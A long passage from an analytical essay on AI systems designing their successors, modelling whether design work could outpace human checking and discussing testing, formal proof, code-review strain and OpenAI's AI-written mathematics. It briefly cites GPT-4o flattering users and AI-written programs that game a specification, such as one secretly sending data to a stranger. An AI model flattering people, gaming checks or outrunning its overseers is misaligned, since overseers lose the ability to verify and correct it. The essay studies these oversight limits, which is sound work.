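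The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. One AI reviewer, a subagent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and rarely rethought the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues consider using such a reviewer as the missing judge to train better researchers, but note that both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

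Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, and those results could be quite different.

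Writing a NeurIPS paper is also an imperfect test of design work. Conference reviewers want originality and clear prose, whereas a company mainly wants a change that works. Some of the agents' faults, such as exceeding the page limit, would hardly matter inside a company, but others would matter a great deal. An agent that abandons a promising idea after one weak test will waste good ideas in any laboratory, and one that mistakes a few failures for a general result will mislead anyone who relies on it.

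These results need not conflict with another of Anthropic's figures. The company reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions on the most open-ended tasks its staff set, as judged by a Claude model. In the example it gives, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The method was open-ended, since nobody told Claude how to find the cause, but the goal was clear because anyone could see whether the crashes had stopped. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves when they had learned enough to answer the question, and they failed to judge this correctly.

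Claude may be getting better at this kind of judgement too. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with what the person had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. With 129 cases, the margin of error on the second figure is about eight percentage points either way. More importantly, Anthropic acknowledges that it chose moments at which the human choice was known to be poor, so the test is better evidence of progress between models than of parity with people.

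How far weak judgement holds AI back depends on how much of AI progress requires good judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the leading companies' work is open-ended research and how much is raising a well-specified score. Anthropic argues that most of it is incremental work in which people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Genewein and colleagues' finding that many small changes account for much of the progress in efficiency supports this view. If that is right, AI could do the bulk of design work without ever becoming a good judge of research.

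One obstacle is that a company can try thousands of changes on small models but can afford very few full-sized training runs. Changes that help a small model do not always help a large one, so somebody has to decide which results to trust. In one Anthropic experiment, agents did far better than two human researchers on an AI safety problem, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and automatic scores alone would not have shown that in advance.

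### General models with uneven skills

Dewey imagined a machine that specialised in computer science and mathematics. The systems that now do design work are instead general models, trained first on text about almost everything and then especially hard on tasks that a program can check. They can discuss law and grief in addition to code. Even to flatter people, GPT-4o needed at least a shallow grasp of what they like to hear.

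This weakens one part of Dewey's argument. His specialist knew little about human life, so it might misjudge how bad a failed successor would be. A general model has been trained on a great deal of writing about human life, so it may not make the same mistake.

But Christiano's argument requires a reasoner that is as good as people on every question that bears on whether to build the successor, and neither breadth nor a high average guarantees that. Suppose we could score a system's skill relative to people, with 1 meaning parity, and it scored 5 at programming, 5 at mathematics and 0.3 at judging what the evidence supports. Its average would be about 3.4, but Christiano's argument depends on its lowest score. Dewey's worry about a specialist therefore also applies to a general system that is worse than people on any of those questions.

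Poor judgement about what the evidence supports is a serious weakness in an AI that designs other AI systems. A designer that treats six failed tests as proof that something cannot work might also treat six clean tests as proof that a successor is safe. At present this weakness keeps people in the process, because they have to make the judgements that the agents make badly. If developers fix it before they hand those judgements over, the interval between t_D and t_H may be short. They might instead work around it by having AI systems try enormous numbers of small changes and keep whatever scores well. AI would then do most of the design work by any ordinary measure and still be a poor judge of what it had built. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes this outcome more likely, since it strengthens skills that a program can grade and does less for the rest.

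This could matter even if people stayed involved in the process. In a May review of the research section of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticised the company's argument for omitting the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. A few people could stay nominally in charge, choosing the goals and approving the results, while AI systems made thousands of smaller choices that the results depended on.

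OpenAI is planning for something close to Dewey's order. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Such a system would take over some of the decisions that OpenAI's researchers still make. According to a summary of Will Douglas Heaven's article *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, does not expect systems "as smart as people in all ways" by then, but argues that systems can be transformative without being that smart. The date is a target rather than a forecast, and agents that needed human help on most half-day tasks this summer are still far from meeting it. But if OpenAI meets its target and Pachocki is right, AI will be doing much of the work of designing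 its successors while it still reasons worse than people about some things.

In Dewey's other scenario, people drop out because the machine changes too quickly for them to help. This does not depend on which abilities the AI gains first.

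## Could design work come faster than people can check it?

People fall behind when the next design arrives before they have finished checking the last one. Whether that happens depends on how long a design takes, how long a check takes, and how both change as the systems improve. One can therefore model Dewey's second scenario numerically, although several numbers have to be guesses.

It helps to know roughly how many designs there would be. If each improvement raises a system's efficiency by a fraction g, a total gain of G takes

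n = ln G / ln(1 + g)

improvements. The 13.8-fold gain from Christiano's ten steps of 30 per cent would take about 264 steps of 1 per cent. The 190-fold gain that Fallenstein considered would take 20 steps of 30 per cent, 108 of 5 per cent or 527 of 1 per cent. Even with very small steps, then, the count stays far below "billions". But the count alone doesn't show whether people can keep up. A team could examine 54 designs carefully over ten years and would have no hope of doing so in a month.

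### A toy model

This toy model uses invented rules. An AI system takes 12 weeks to produce a successor that is 30 per cent more efficient and works 1.3 times as fast. The successor therefore makes the next improvement of the same size in 12/1.3, or about 9.2, weeks, and the time keeps shrinking by the same factor because improvements never get harder to find. A team of people takes two weeks to check each design, one at a time, and the AI systems carry on without waiting for the result.

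The starting interval is close to the present pace. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 30 per cent gain takes about 12.4 weeks (52 × ln 1.3 / ln 3).

| Improvement | Weeks it takes | Week it arrives | Efficiency compared with the start | Week the check ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.3 | 14.0 |
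| 4 | 5.5 | 33.8 | 2.9 | 35.8 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 43.7 | 6.3 | 45.7 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 45.6 | 8.2 | 47.7 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 51.7 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 51.0 | 51 | 61.7 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 51.7 | 190 | 71.7 |

The team keeps up for most of a year. It finishes its first check seven weeks before the second design arrives. But after seven improvements, the next one takes only 1.9 weeks, and the queue grows from then on. The team finishes checking the tenth design almost exactly when the twentieth arrives. If it finds a fault in the tenth, the ten later designs may all have inherited it.

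A second team could check every other design, which would double the number of checks per month. But the verdict on each design would still come two weeks later, and during that time the successor is designing something else.

The intervals also add up to a finite total. An endless series of improvements fits into

12 / (1 − 1/1.3) = 52 weeks

which no real process could achieve. The model is useful only for its early part, and the team is already in trouble there.

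### Changing the assumptions

At the start, checking a design takes a sixth as long as producing it. Suppose each improvement multiplies the ratio of checking time to design time by ρ. Checking a design then takes longer than producing the next one once the number of improvements exceeds ln 6 / ln ρ. In the basic model ρ is 1.3 and the threshold is 6.8, so the team falls behind after the seventh improvement.

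| Assumption | ρ | Improvements before the team falls behind | Week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 1.30 | 7 | 44 |
| Each check takes 10% longer than the last | 1.43 | 6 | 41 |
| Each check takes 1/1.15 of the time of the last | 1.13 | 15 | 51 |
| Each check takes 1/1.3 of the time of the last | 1.00 | never | never |
| Each improvement takes 20% more work than the last | 1.08 | 23 | 131 |
| Each improvement takes 30% more work than the last | 1.00 | never | never |

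If designs grow stranger and so take longer to check, the team in this model falls behind only one improvement and less than three weeks sooner, because the shrinking intervals between improvements would soon have left it behind anyway.

Faster checking helps less than it seems to. If the team shortens each check by a factor of 1.15 compared with the last, it keeps up with 15 improvements instead of seven, but it gains only about seven weeks because the extra improvements come so close together. Halving every check to one week from the start gains less than five weeks. The team can keep up indefinitely only if checking speeds up as fast as designing does, which people could hardly manage without AI's help.

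The difficulty of finding improvements matters far more. If each improvement takes 20 per cent more work than the last, the team has two and a half years before designs come faster than it can check them. If each takes 30 per cent more, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and new designs keep arriving every 12 weeks.

Dewey's smaller steps make the problem worse in one respect. At the same overall pace, the first 5 per cent gain would arrive after about 2.2 weeks (12 × ln 1.05 / ln 1.3). A team that needed two weeks to check a change of any size would be busy almost constantly from the start and would fall behind after three changes. A smaller change probably takes less time to check, but perhaps still more than a sixth as long, because the team has to run much the same tests whatever has changed.

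### What waiting would cost

Christiano's answer to a stream of small changes was to save them up and release them in batches. The cost is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let E be the efficiency of the design system in use, starting at 1, and suppose that the system adds to efficiency at a rate equal to E. If developers put every small gain to use at once, then dE/dt = E, and efficiency reaches 1.3 after ln 1.3 = 0.262 units of time. If they wait until they have assembled the full 30 per cent, the system in use keeps working at a speed of 1, and the same gain takes 0.300 units. Progress then runs at

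0.262 / 0.300 ≈ 87.5 per cent

of full speed, a loss of about 12.5 per cent. The loss doesn't get worse with repetition. The next batch has to add 0.39 at a speed of 1.3, which again takes 0.300 units.

The Arbital version of Christiano's post puts the loss below 25 per cent. If speed rises in proportion to efficiency, this bound holds however gains arrive within a batch. The system in use never runs below 1/1.3 of the speed it could have had, so the loss cannot exceed 23 per cent. Under the toy model's rules, where improvements don't get harder, the loss is about 12 per cent.

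So batching takes little time, but this calculation counts only the time spent assembling a batch, not the time the system stands idle while people check it. If the AI systems in the toy model had to wait for approval, every cycle would last two weeks longer. Ten improvements would take 68 weeks instead of 48, and twenty would take 92 instead of 52. Waiting would take up a seventh of the cycle at first, and more than half by the eighth improvement, so the company would have the most reason to skip the check when the systems were most capable.

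A company might instead keep the interval at 12 weeks and let the batches grow. In the toy model, successive batches would then multiply efficiency by 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.2 and 5.4. The team would have only five designs to check in 60 weeks, but the fifth would be more than five times as efficient as the system before it. Christiano's estimate holds for batches of a fixed size, which come closer together as design work accelerates.

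### Whether progress would speed up

Whether design work could come faster than people can check it depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the clearest account of the condition for acceleration. It examines whether better software alone could make progress faster and faster if AI systems could do all the work of AI research and the amount of computing hardware stayed constant.

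Its simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes a paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes eight months. As in the toy model, progress accelerates when each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

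Forethought expresses this with a quantity r, the number of times that software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. It follows that each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 the doublings come at a steady pace. At r = 3 each takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and at r = 0.7 each takes 35 per cent longer.

In the toy model, if each 30 per cent gain takes 20 per cent more work than the last, r is ln 1.3 / ln 1.2, or about 1.4. By coincidence, this is also Epoch AI's median estimate of r for image recognition, which Forethought cites, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. At 2.4, the checkers in the toy model would fall behind after 12 improvements, in about week 71, while at 0.8 they would never fall behind. So even where researchers have measured r most directly, the data are too uncertain to show whether people would keep up.

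Image recognition is also a narrow field with an unusually clear measure of progress. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Forethought adjusts upward for gains that these figures miss, such as improvements after a model's main training, and roughly guesses a value between 1 and 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more processors for experiments, and this growth would stop if hardware were fixed.

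*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a larger correction by treating research as the joint product of labour and computing, with computing responsible for about two thirds. On that assumption, doubling the number of AI researchers on the same processors multiplies research output by only 2^(1/3), or 1.26. This cuts the effective return to about a third of its earlier value, which puts it below 1. Forethought would reply that many capable AI researchers could get more out of each experiment, for instance by catching flawed designs beforehand and stopping runs early, and that more efficient software lets experiments use less computing. Both arguments are plausible, and only tests seem likely to show which effect is larger. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes one such test, in which research teams get randomly chosen computing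 budgets.

The measure of software progress may be faulty. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the apparent progress may have come from better data, or from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get larger. This is in tension with the view that progress comes from many small improvements. If a few large changes account for most of the progress, checkers would have fewer designs to examine and more reason to examine each one closely. And if those changes help mainly in larger training runs, progress would slow once the amount of hardware stopped growing.

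Even if r were below 1, design work could outrun checking if its speed rose suddenly. Forethought expects the number of AI researchers to jump when AI can do the whole job, and imagines software doubling in the first month, compared with roughly every six months now. If r were 0.7, each later doubling would take longer, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. At the initial pace, a 30 per cent gain takes about 11 days. A team that needed two weeks to check each such gain would start out behind and could catch up fairly soon as progress slowed, but a team that needed a month would stay behind for several months.

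### How short a cycle can get

Ord looks at how long each turn of the cycle takes, which he calls the generation time. Many models of self-improvement treat growth as continuous, so that each tiny gain feeds back at once. In practice, a successor can't contribute until a company has built it, trained it and started using it. Ord shows that an endless series of improvements can fit into a finite time only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough, however large each improvement is.

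In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which the times between improvements shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Suppose AI systems take over the work of doubling computer speed, and run on the computers they speed up. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and the whole series ends after four years. Intervals of 12, 6, 4 and 3 weeks, where the nth improvement takes 12/n weeks, also shrink, but their sum grows without limit.

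Checkers can fall behind even if the AI never makes infinitely many improvements in a finite time. In the series of 12/n weeks, which has no such runaway, the seventh improvement takes 1.7 weeks. A team that needed two weeks per check would therefore fall behind after six improvements, in week 29, which is earlier than in the toy model. Ord makes a similar point about danger in general, arguing that even a constant speed-up would be alarming if it packed a decade of progress into each year.

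Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, but those gains should soon run out if the underlying model stays the same. If the generation time levels off and each generation still brings the same proportional gain, growth settles into a steady exponential, perhaps a very fast one.

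Training time is currently the most obvious limit on how short each loop of self-improvement can be. Forethought accepts that it would slow an acceleration but doubts it would prevent one. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could use a factor of three to shorten a two-month run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger system. Ord objects that each loop probably has some minimum time that nobody can remove.

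A compulsory human check would also set a minimum time between successors. If the AI systems in the toy model had to wait two weeks for each approval, design time would shrink towards zero but the wait would remain. Efficiency would then rise by 30 per cent every two weeks or so, doubling about every 5.3 weeks. This is still extraordinarily fast, but the team would have examined every successor before it began to design the next.

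Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into a fuller model, which has the ratio

R = χa / σ

at its centre. Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of this that survives testing and integration and reaches the successor, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, a small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. When R is below 1, its effects die away. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related threshold.

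The delay τ, from a gain in ability to its effect on later research, limits how fast the process can go. A small lead can grow at a rate of at most ln R / τ, however many researchers a company has. With R at 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the lead would take at least ten months to double. Human review adds to τ, and if reviewers cannot handle everything that arrives, it also lowers χ because good ideas never reach the successor. Neither effect depends on how much of the work people do. Burtsev points out that χ can be high with people heavily involved if they evaluate and integrate AI contributions efficiently.

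In Burtsev's scenarios the delay is half a year. Getting from broad competence to far greater ability takes 72 years without feedback from AI to AI research, but only 0.45 years with the strongest feedback, which is less than the delay. In that case, people would not have time to study one generation unhurriedly before the next arrived. But Burtsev chose these values to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, and says that existing evidence does not determine a, χ or σ.

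A company also might not notice when it crossed the threshold. The change is gradual, so progress with R slightly above 1 looks at first like ordinary acceleration, and heavy spending can produce rapid progress with R below 1. Several companies could each stay below the threshold but exceed it together by learning from one another's advances. Ord uses different mathematics and reaches a similarly cautious conclusion, that growth over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times. These reports would help checkers even if they revealed nothing about explosions, because the generation time is roughly how long checkers have to do their work.

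### Lambert's case for friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert does not expect any of the explosive cases. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he argues that AI will become central to its own development, but friction will make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight. If he is right, the problem in the toy model disappears. If efficiency rose by the same absolute amount every 12 weeks, each gain would be proportionally smaller than the last, and the team would always have 12 weeks to check it.

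Lambert argues that AI agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. He reckons that more than 90 per cent of the challenge in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse elsewhere. As a doctoral student he saw great excitement about software that would automatically search for better model designs, but the software never changed his job. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, because those tools could not write code or run a research project, and present agents can to some extent.

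Lambert also doubts that thousands of agents can work usefully on one problem, because they are copies of similar models, tend to produce similar ideas, and need people to direct them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents. Some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. He appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share s of a job cannot go any faster, speeding up the rest can make the whole job at most 1/s times as fast. In the toy model with compulsory approval, checking takes two of the first 14 weeks, so faster design could make the cycle at most seven times as fast.

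Lambert adds that leaders at AI companies decide who gets expensive computing resources, and he doubts they would leave billions of dollars' worth to AI systems working alone. He considers this a minor source of friction, but one that better models will not remove.

These brakes differ in how much they would help a checker. A long training run slows design work even if nobody is supervising it, and gives people time to study the previous system. Human supervision slows the work only while a company insists on it. Lambert treats the intuition of the few best researchers as the final bottleneck, but a company in a hurry could let the agents proceed with less of it, and progress would then speed up partly because people were checking less.

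## Can people check a design that they could not have produced?

People checking an AI's design work may have plenty of time and still face work that none of them could have done. Outside AI, a passenger who can't fly a plane can still tell that it has landed at the wrong airport, but she can't tell whether the mechanics skipped an inspection the night before. Checking an AI's design work includes both kinds of task, and the dispute over how well people can do it is partly about which kind matters more.

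### The case that checking is easier

Someone who wants to split 2,027,651,281 into two smaller factors by the obvious method has to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, through more than 4,000 prime numbers. Someone who is given the answer, 44,021 × 46,061, can confirm it with a single multiplication, no matter who found the factors or whether the finder is honest.

Similarly, a mathematician may need years to find a proof, but a reader only has to check that each line follows from earlier ones. Checking a proof is slower and less certain than multiplying two numbers, since readers get tired and proofs skip steps, but it is still far easier than finding the proof.

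Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, generalised from cases like these in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argued that evaluating something is easier than producing it in most fields, including academic research. If so, AI systems could do alignment research that people could not do themselves, and people would only have to judge the results. Christiano has long held a similar view of research.

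Some design work is easy to check, even for people who could not have produced it. To check whether an AI system has made a piece of training code twice as fast without changing what it computes, an engineer can time both versions and compare their outputs, even if she doesn't understand how the speedup works.

### Not knowing what to look for

The alignment researcher John Wentworth disagreed in a post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). Factorising belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists define by how easy their solutions are to check, so it is unsurprising that checking is easy there. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. This is easy to do, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever.

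This example is less damaging than it looks, because checkers don't have to accept every kind of program. They can require each loop to have a visible limit, or require the designer to supply a proof along with the program. A capable designer can often make its work easier to check. But people must then reject good designs that nobody can put into a checkable form, and a company in a race may not want to do that.

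Another of Wentworth's examples from that year, about air conditioners, is harder to answer. A portable air conditioner with a single hose blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm outside air into the house through gaps. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and leave good reviews. A thermometer in the next room would show the problem, but buyers who don't know about the problem have no reason to put one there. Wentworth's readers argued about how much cooling these machines waste, but his point doesn't depend on the amount.

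OpenAI was in a similar position when it released a flattering version of GPT-4o without a test for flattery. Leike's argument is therefore strong for checking whether a change works, weaker for checking whether it is an improvement, and weakest for checking whether the new system is aligned, because nobody can list everything a checker should look for.

Christiano's partial answer is that researchers can try to produce a failure on purpose in systems too weak to do much harm, and learn what it looks like. If a safety method relies on understanding a model's inner workings, they can test on today's models whether they achieve that understanding. This helps with failures that people can imagine and that already occur in weaker systems, but not with those that appear only in a much more capable successor.

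### Formal proof

People can check some designs without understanding them. In formal verification, a person writes down exactly what a program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the program does this for every possible input. Nobody has to follow the program or the proof, but people have to trust the proof checker, which can be a small program that many experts have examined. They also have to make sure that the written requirements describe what they want the program to do.

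Writing the right specification is harder than it sounds. Suppose an AI system writes a program to sort lists of numbers, and the specification requires only that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. A proof that the program meets the specification would be valid even though the program is useless.

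The checker might add that the output must be as long as the input, but a program that returns 0, 0, 0 for every list of three numbers would still pass. She might also require every number in the output to come from the input, but then a program could turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. She wants an output that is in order and contains each number exactly as often as the input does.

Even this specification leaves out whatever she did not think to mention. A program could meet it by trying every possible ordering of the list until it reached the sorted one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so at a billion a second the search could take 77 years. Another program could sort the list correctly and also send a copy to a stranger. An honest programmer would be unlikely to write either program by accident, but if developers train an AI system by rewarding any program that meets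 the specification, they will reward these too.

Formal proof still saves people a lot of work. The specification for sorting takes two lines whether the program has ten lines or ten thousand, so people do not have to read more as the design grows. The method suits parts of AI design that have an exact purpose, such as the code that spreads a training run across many machines.

### Testing

Where nobody has a proof, people test. Suppose that a system fails in a fraction p of the situations in which people use it, and that testers try n situations drawn independently from the same range. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives, for small p,

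p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Three hundred clean tests give a bound of 1 per cent. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean tests, and a system failing at that rate would still fail, on average, a thousand times in a billion uses.

The rule assumes that testers recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only a fraction d, failures come to light at the rate pd, and the bound becomes

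p < 3 / (nd)

Testers who spot one failure in ten therefore need thirty million clean tests to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. If they have no idea what the failure looks like, they spot none of them, so d is zero and no amount of testing helps. Wentworth's buyers were in this position, and their thousands of satisfied reviews gave almost no evidence about the air coming in elsewhere.

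The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Suppose one real situation in 10,000 is of a kind the testers never include, and the system fails every time it occurs. The system's failure rate is then at least a hundred times the bound of one in a million, and another three million similar tests would not reveal this. Testers usually find more faults if they search for them deliberately instead of sampling at random. But if that search finds none, they can no longer use the rule of three to estimate how rare the remaining faults are.

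Self-improvement increases the amount of testing needed. Each successor is a different system, so strictly speaking, testing has to start over. People also give more capable systems harder jobs, which the old tests do not cover.

### How reviewers of code are coping

Much design work is code, and a software company is a good place to see what people do when AI writes more of it than they can comfortably read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one such company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave staff a year to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague traditionally reads before it is merged. The company did not limit how much its developers could use AI tools.

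Output did double, though it took ten months. By then, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. The median change had grown from 35 lines to 61, and review had changed even more.

| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
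| Share on which a human reviewer commented | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Given the shares in the table, this means people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many changes as before, but about nine times as many changes received no human review. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment.

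Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. After merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same place than a new feature.

These results could mean that the AI reviewers worked, or that nobody had yet noticed the damage. He and colleagues can't determine which. People revert a change only after someone notices a fault, so reverts miss hidden defects for the same reason that tests do. Reverts also miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company may have applied its AI label mainly to safer changes. The merge rate is also less informative than it used to be, because reviewers who approve without comment and software that approves automatically now control much of what gets merged.

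The doubling had several causes. Developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started, relative to coworkers' output in the same month. By this stricter measure, the tools raised output about 1.5-fold. The cause hardly matters for checking, since reviewers have the same number of changes to check either way.

When people did review AI-authored changes, they seem to have put effort into it. He and colleagues found that, allowing for size, these changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging than other changes by the same developer in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) instead reports that changes written by AI agents merged faster on average than human ones, although four of the five agents drew more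 comments. The paper suggests that narrower scope may explain the faster merging. He and colleagues allow for size, so their figures are the better guide to how much attention an AI-written change needs.

This was one company selling customer support software, and conditions there were unusually favourable to AI. Projects closer to AI research show a similar strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier rate on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46 per cent on the rest.

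The falling comment rate is only suggestive. With nearly three times as much code, a rate of 46 per cent could still mean more comments in total, and a reviewer may read carefully and have no comments. The share of ordinary changes that somebody reviewed held steady at about 80 per cent. For the 42 accounts that used automated tools to submit changes in bulk, the share was much lower, and below 30 per cent by one count.

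Evidence from inside the leading companies is mostly anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he now barely looks at raw code and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot understand. The code figures support their claim about volume, but recent events in mathematics suggest that the two problems may arrive closer together than they expect.

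### What happened to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics ought to be the easiest field in which to check AI work, because the statement of a problem defines what counts as a solution. A computer can also check a proof written in a suitable language, most commonly Lean.

People have checked some AI results with little trouble. OpenAI says that outside mathematicians checked its model's disproof of an old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and wrote a companion paper to explain it. In August 2026 the company published ten more results, all with complete Lean proofs, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

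On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. An unreleased model wrote them after the company gave it about 4,000 problems, and they fall into 372 families of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so the whole collection took the equivalent of about 1,100 hours if each family counts as one result, or 2,200 if each manuscript does. A referee who spent one 40-hour week on each manuscript would need about 14 years.

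Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, by the repository's own figures, about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's collection of AI-produced mathematics have a Lean proof. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

The first errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also repaired proofs and corrected claims in 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI says its own audit found the wrong sign, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts. Before it was found,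 the mistake had passed from one piece of work into two others, just as a fault in one AI system could pass to its successors.

Referees have since reviewed only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of the thirty had a Lean proof. He expects acceptance to take time. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results that Lean has not checked.

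Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. This weakens the argument from written proofs. Checking a proof is easier than finding it only if the proof is written for a reader, and OpenAI had judged its results significant without making sure that people could follow them. Better writing would help a good deal, and OpenAI has promised clearer explanations in future.

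### Certified but not understood

OpenAI made its best-known claim on 8 September, when it announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the equations that describe fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model spent 88 hours finding the solution and 17 hours formalising and verifying it. Machine checking thus took about a fifth as long as finding the solution, close to the one-to-six starting ratio in the previous section's toy model. Human checking has taken much longer, and mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument two months later.

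Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, so the problem has probably been solved, but the argument in the paper may not be the one that the computer checked. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem also accuse OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies. That dispute over credit does not affect whether the proof is correct.

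A Lean proof certifies only the statement as written in Lean. People still have to check that this statement, including all its definitions, expresses the problem they care about. The sorting program raised the same difficulty, but here the definitions can be very long.

In November, five physicists checked OpenAI's claim that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that underlies much of particle physics is mathematically sound. They confirmed that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The check took about two weeks and gave them good reason to believe a result that they could not have produced and cannot fully explain.

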